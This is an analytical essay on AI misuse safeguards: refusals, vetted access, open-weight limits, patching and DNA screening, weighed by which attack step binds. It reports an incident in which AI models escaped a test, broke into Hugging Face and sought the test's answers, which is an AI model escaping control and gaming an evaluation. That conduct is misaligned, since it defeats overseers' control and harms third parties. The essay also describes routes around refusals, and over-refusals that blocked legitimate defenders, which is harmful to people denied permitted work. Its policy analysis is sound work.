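The result also depends heavily on the estimates for the worst attacks. The model assumes 12 attempts a year to compromise a country's systems, a 10% chance that each succeeds, and $10 billion of damage from each success. If AI raised that chance to 50%, the extra harm would be $48 billion a year, almost as much as the harm from all the additional petty crime.

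For still larger disasters, a tiny change in probability is enough to outweigh a large rise in smaller harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI causes 100,000 more frauds a year at $10,000 each, and also raises the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. The frauds add $1 billion of harm a year, and the higher chance of catastrophe adds $5 billion of expected harm. But the catastrophe would not happen in most decades, so an analyst who relied on crime statistics would notice the frauds and miss the larger increase in expected harm.

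One weakness of this reasoning is that a small enough probability and a large enough loss can support almost any conclusion. If the true increase were 0.01 percentage points, the catastrophe would add only $0.5 billion and the frauds would matter more. No historical record could distinguish the two cases. The December 2025 modellers recognise part of the problem. They say that experts find it hard to include extreme outcomes when estimating an average, and suggest modelling those outcomes separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. That chance is no easier to estimate, but using it prevents many small crimes from obscuring a rare disaster, or the reverse.

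The answer also depends on how much harm counts as a disaster. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues aim their proposed biology threshold at mass-casualty attacks, because the companies' thresholds describe harm on that scale. A model that made a smaller attack much easier could therefore enable harm that the law calls catastrophic without crossing their threshold.

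## Choosing safeguards by the constraint that binds

The binding constraint is a starting point for deciding which step of an attack to guard. Where production holds attackers back, as it did with sexual deepfakes, limits on models and tools can cut harm directly. Where it does not, the same effort usually does more when directed at distribution, payment, materials or helping targets withstand attacks and recover. Most ransomware victims already refuse to pay, for instance, so a gang that breaks into more companies may earn no more. A government would probably gain more by helping companies restore their files than by making break-ins slightly more expensive, since a company that recovers quickly has less reason to pay and loses less work.

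A constraint binds if easing it would raise harm, so the rule doesn't settle what happens when a safeguard makes a step harder. Tightening a step that doesn't bind may do nothing, or it may make that step the new binding constraint, depending on how the steps combine.

### One budget under two models

Suppose a government has $1 million to spend against an operation that makes and delivers fake items. The money will pay for one of two safeguards. One halves the operation's capacity to make items, and the other halves its capacity to deliver them. All the figures in the table are invented.

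| How the steps combine | No safeguard | Making halved | Delivery halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: 80% chance of making a workable item, 10% chance of delivering it | 8% chance of success | 4% | 4% |
| Fixed proportions: 8,000 items made a day, capacity to deliver 1,000 | 1,000 delivered | 1,000 | 500 |

In the chain model the two safeguards give the same protection, so the government should choose the cheaper one. If it could halve production for only $250,000, it would get the same protection for a quarter of the money. Under fixed proportions, the production safeguard gives no protection until it removes more than seven-eighths of the operation's output, because until then the operation still makes as many items as it can deliver.

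Bulk operations that have unused stocks of an input are closer to fixed proportions. If thieves really had up to 10,000 stolen bank logins for every money mule, halving the number of logins would still have left up to 5,000 per mule. An attempt to make a biological weapon is closer to the chain, because any stage can fail and the attacker rarely has a surplus of any input.

Cheap retries weaken the chain result. Suppose a safeguard halved the success rate of the agents in the autumn 2026 hacking campaign, from one in 12 to one in 24. The hacker could try twice as many sites, and each break-in would cost about $100 instead of $50. If he could afford that, the safeguard would protect only the sites worth between $50 and $100 to him. Someone whose laboratory attempts each take eight weeks can't double them as easily.

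### Four tests for a safeguard

A safeguard on the right step can still fail. Four tests help predict whether it will: whether attackers can bypass the step, how difficult or expensive it would be for them to switch to another route, how much the safeguard burdens legitimate users, and how long it will last.

Even a perfect safeguard on one route stops only the attackers who don't switch to another. If 70% switch, it stops at most 30%. Whether attackers switch depends partly on how easily they can find a substitute and how motivated they are. Spammers, for example, could replace a lost web address far more easily than a lost merchant account. A small inconvenience may deter a teenager acting on a passing impulse but not a criminal gang.

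The burden on legitimate users depends heavily on how rare the attackers are. Suppose an AI company receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, or more than 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. With the same error rates, a filter for requests that honest users rarely make would block far fewer legitimate requests, because it would examine far fewer of them.

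Whether a safeguard is worth building depends partly on how long it will last compared with how long it takes to build. A filter that a company adds in a week may be worth having even if it becomes useless after six months, but a law that takes three years to pass is a poor way to protect a six-month technical lead.

### Refusals, account bans and the attack on Hugging Face

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter what users ask for and ban accounts that break the rules. Guru and colleagues describe filters on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. These measures make harmful capabilities harder to produce and, now that agents do so much of the work, also limit the labour and skill attackers can get from AI. Bans are harder to apply to the riskiest users, because the number and type of techniques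 they used often looked ordinary.

Attackers can also use another company's model. Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the agents in the autumn 2026 campaign ran on a combination of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that open models can be similarly capable and cheaper, though possibly harder to set up. The main obstacle to switching is therefore some extra work, which should stop casual misuse more often than organised crime.

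Safeguards burden honest users most in security, where defenders handle the same material as attackers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how the filter blocked a question put to Claude Code in April about new configuration options in a common programming tool.

A more serious case followed in July, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, and did in hours an analysis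 that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data inside the company.

Fortune identified the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The attacker was a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test and were looking for the test's answers. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI had switched off the guardrails for that test. Willison, a programmer, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

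The case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a defender at a bad moment, but weak evidence about whether they stop criminals, because no criminal was involved and no customer filter applied to the attacking models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks concluded from the case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. That follows only if everyone refused by an American model switches to a Chinese one, and some people surely give up. Hugging Face didn't want its experience to count against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

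### Restricted access to strong cyber models

A company can give its strongest model only to users it has vetted, instead of refusing everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start by letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. It added about 150 more in June, many of them in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

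Other estimates of the head start are shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began solving some of the tasks early in 2026, and that the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so later in the year. The best closed models still had a clear lead on the hardest tests, mainly because they were more reliable over long operations.

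In October Anthropic expanded a second route, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for security professionals at three levels. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench:

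| Type of access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Protection at that level therefore depends on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do. Anthropic keeps the data of nearly everyone in the programme for this monitoring.

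Vetting can delay or exclude legitimate defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days to review an application for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was making the longer reviews overrun. Individuals must show government identification and can apply only for the lowest level. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers. These checks are reasonable but favour established firms. Even a two-day review would have taken up about half of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 9 to 13 July, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

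Access is also scarce, and who gets it depends on contacts. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI already had a similar two-tier system. Security teams with nobody to lobby for them had to wait, although Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

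### Patching as the defenders' own constraint

A head start is useful only if defenders can fix what they find. By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Outside experts, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

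If volunteers fix serious flaws one at a time and each takes two weeks, ten flaws take 20 weeks and 50 take almost two years. A head start of six to twelve months is enough to fix ten flaws but not 50. Users then have to install each fix, which can take many more months.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction delayed attackers less than it seemed to, because they could already get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic had practical reasons for some of the secrecy and delay, since the industry usually allows 90 days before disclosure and publishing a flaw before its fix would expose users.

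Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but when Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort in October, it conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new effort includes free scans for open-source projects and engineers who work on site with operators of critical infrastructure. The engineers, and any help with writing and testing fixes, are probably more valuable than the scans, because scanning alone would add to a list of flaws that maintainers already can't get through.

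Maintainers don't need to fix every flaw at the same speed. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, The Hacker News reports. That is 0.67%, compared with roughly 0.2% in the older research on mass attackers. The figure doesn't show that the other 298 were harmless, because defenders may have fixed some of them before attackers could use them, and cheaper attacks could raise the share. But it suggests that maintainers could save a great deal of work by sorting flaws by how likely attackers are to use them.

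Patching a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, whichever model found it, and attackers must then find another. The defender's own staff have to do the work, and a hurried fix can introduce new errors.

### Limits on open-weight releases and the Moonshot case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and filters or bans on the developer's service do not affect people who run a copy. The developer therefore has full control only before release.

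Moonshot tried a partial limit after noticing, while training Kimi K3.1 Pro, that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, allowing a rare direct comparison.

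| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The figures for the other two models come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the rest of its extra training had raised the score by far more. Exploiting a flaw seems to depend mostly on general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product.

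The model had three attempts at each task, which makes the effect look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, or by roughly a fifth. An attacker who can retry can recover much of that loss.

Moonshot's case looks somewhat better on marginal risk. The uncut version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model on this test, and the released version scores lower, so the removals may have kept the release from extending what open models could already do, which was the company's stated aim. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But if every developer needs only to stay just behind a rival, the baseline can rise with each release, and a model that solves 81% of such tasks would have been alarming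 a year earlier.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Like restricted access, a delay gives defenders time, but only until another developer releases a similar model. It helps most when the delayed model would otherwise have been the strongest one freely available.

### Safeguards away from the model

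Controls on image tools show why a safeguard should be judged both by the routes it leaves open and by how much effort it takes to switch to them. Someone who wants a sexual deepfake can download a model, so a control on one popular chatbot leaves a route open. Yet the surge of images on X suggested that many people had never bothered to learn to use such a model. If nine in ten users gave up when the easy version disappeared, the control would prevent nine-tenths of the images, even though the downloadable model works just as well. Honest users would lose little, because software that undresses strangers has hardly any legitimate use.

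Platforms can limit a campaign's distribution by removing its networks of fake accounts. Since a few large accounts can bring in most of the views, the number of followers a campaign loses is a better measure of success than the number of accounts removed. Honest groups can also resemble fake networks, as when fifty volunteers post the same appeal for the town library on the same evening. Platforms can't stop a campaign whose articles appear on news sites, where editors would do more by checking that contributors exist.

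Action against payment accounts worked on sellers of counterfeit software while brand owners kept reporting the accounts, but much less well where nobody followed up. It has some effect on criminals who need money and none on spies or saboteurs. Screening DNA orders controls access to materials, so it works whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Its strength depends on how many suppliers take part, and it subjects scientists to checks and occasional delays.

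The comparison below is a judgement based on this evidence, not a measurement.

| Safeguard | Can attackers route around it? | Cost of switching | Cost to legitimate users | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | Yes, to other models | Low for organised groups, enough to stop some casual users | High in security work, lower elsewhere | Until open models catch up on the task |
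| Restricted access | Not until rivals match the model | High at first | Vetting, delay and exclusion of some small defenders | Roughly 4 to 12 months per model |
| Limits on open-weight releases | Yes, if a similar open model exists | Low if it does, high if not | Loss of a tool for researchers and defenders | Until a similar release |
| Action on coordinated accounts | Partly | High for accounts with real followers | Wrongful suspensions | As long as platforms keep at it |
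| Controls on image tools | Yes | Small, but many people won't pay it | Low | Long for casual users |
| Payment action | Often | Days or weeks for each new account | Some honest merchants lose service | As long as someone keeps reporting |
| DNA order screening | Less easily as more suppliers take part | High for people without specialist skills | Checks and delays | Probably years |
| Faster patching | Only by finding another flaw | The cost of that search | Staff time and interruptions | Permanent for each flaw, but new code brings more |

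The safeguards that last longest don't depend on one company's lead in AI. They act on the target, the payment or the physical material.

### The case for guarding slack steps

The main objection to choosing safeguards this way is that today's binding constraint may be gone before the safeguard meant to replace it is ready. Cyber skills that no public model had at the end of 2025 were available in an open-weight model within a year. In biology, attackers' lack of skill and materials protects people now, but those barriers could weaken at several stages at once. Safeguards arrive more slowly. The rules on DNA screening, for example, were still unsettled more than a year after the 2024 American framework. A government that waits for a constraint to lift before it starts building safeguards may spend years without protection.

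People can learn from the first losses to ordinary crime and respond, but those lessons come too late for the victims of a disaster that kills thousands. A long period without such a disaster also can't show that the barrier against it still works. Estimates of how many people could misuse a virus genome differ widely, which suggests that analysts may also be wrong about which constraint binds.

These numbers, again invented, illustrate the argument. Suppose there is an even chance that a constraint will lift a year from now, after which the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be 1%. A safeguard would halve that chance, but it costs $1 billion and takes three years to build. Starting today would make it ready a year sooner than starting when the constraint lifts. If the constraint does lift, that extra year of protection is worth 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so its expected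 value is $2.5 billion. Starting today also has an even chance of wasting the $1 billion, an expected waste of $0.5 billion, so building early is clearly better. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the extra year would have an expected value of $2.5 million, and waiting would be better.

The chain model also supports the objection. Halving the chance of success at a step that isn't the binding constraint still halves the overall chance, so guarding that step helps even before it binds. Three safeguards that each stop half of all attempts let through one in eight if they fail independently, but may let through one in two if whatever defeats one also defeats the others. Refusals, bans and restricted access for closed models are close to the second case, because a comparable open model weakens all of them together. DNA screening and police work would still function, so adding one of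 those to a company's filters gives more protection than adding another filter.

### The price of guarding everything

Nobody has the resources to guard every step of every possible harm, and safeguards also block legitimate users. If five safeguards each wrongly stop 5% of legitimate users, and their errors are independent, about 23% of them run into at least one. In cyber security, some of those users are defenders, as Hugging Face found. Extra safeguards may also need the same few experts. For example, an engineer who reviews applications for access to a model has less time to fix the flaws the model has found.

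Almost any step might bind one day, so the objection needs limits if it is to guide a budget. It seems sensible to apply it only when the possible harm is too large to learn from by experience and the safeguard would take longer to build than the warning is likely to last. Biological weapons meet both conditions. Cheap political articles meet neither, since their harm builds up gradually and platforms can change their rules within weeks. Some cyber attacks meet both and others don't, and a fraud against a small shop may begin with the same kind of flaw as an attack that shuts down a national power grid.

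Where both conditions hold, some of the burden can be postponed. DNA suppliers can set up customer checks now for a short list of dangerous sequences and lengthen the list later. An AI company can build a system for verifying users before it is needed, and tighten the rules when tests show that a constraint is weakening. Most of the delay comes from agreeing on rules and building systems, so doing that work early makes it much faster to tighten safeguards later, without imposing the full burden on honest users from the start.

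This approach doesn't work for open weights, because a developer can't take back a model it has released too freely, as a company can relax an overly strict filter on a hosted model. That is a strong reason to test a model thoroughly before release if it might help with a mass-casualty attack, even while a lack of skill or materials stops nearly everyone from carrying one out. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model whose likely misuse is crude propaganda or petty fraud, because researchers, small companies and security teams would lose a tool that attackers could largely replace.
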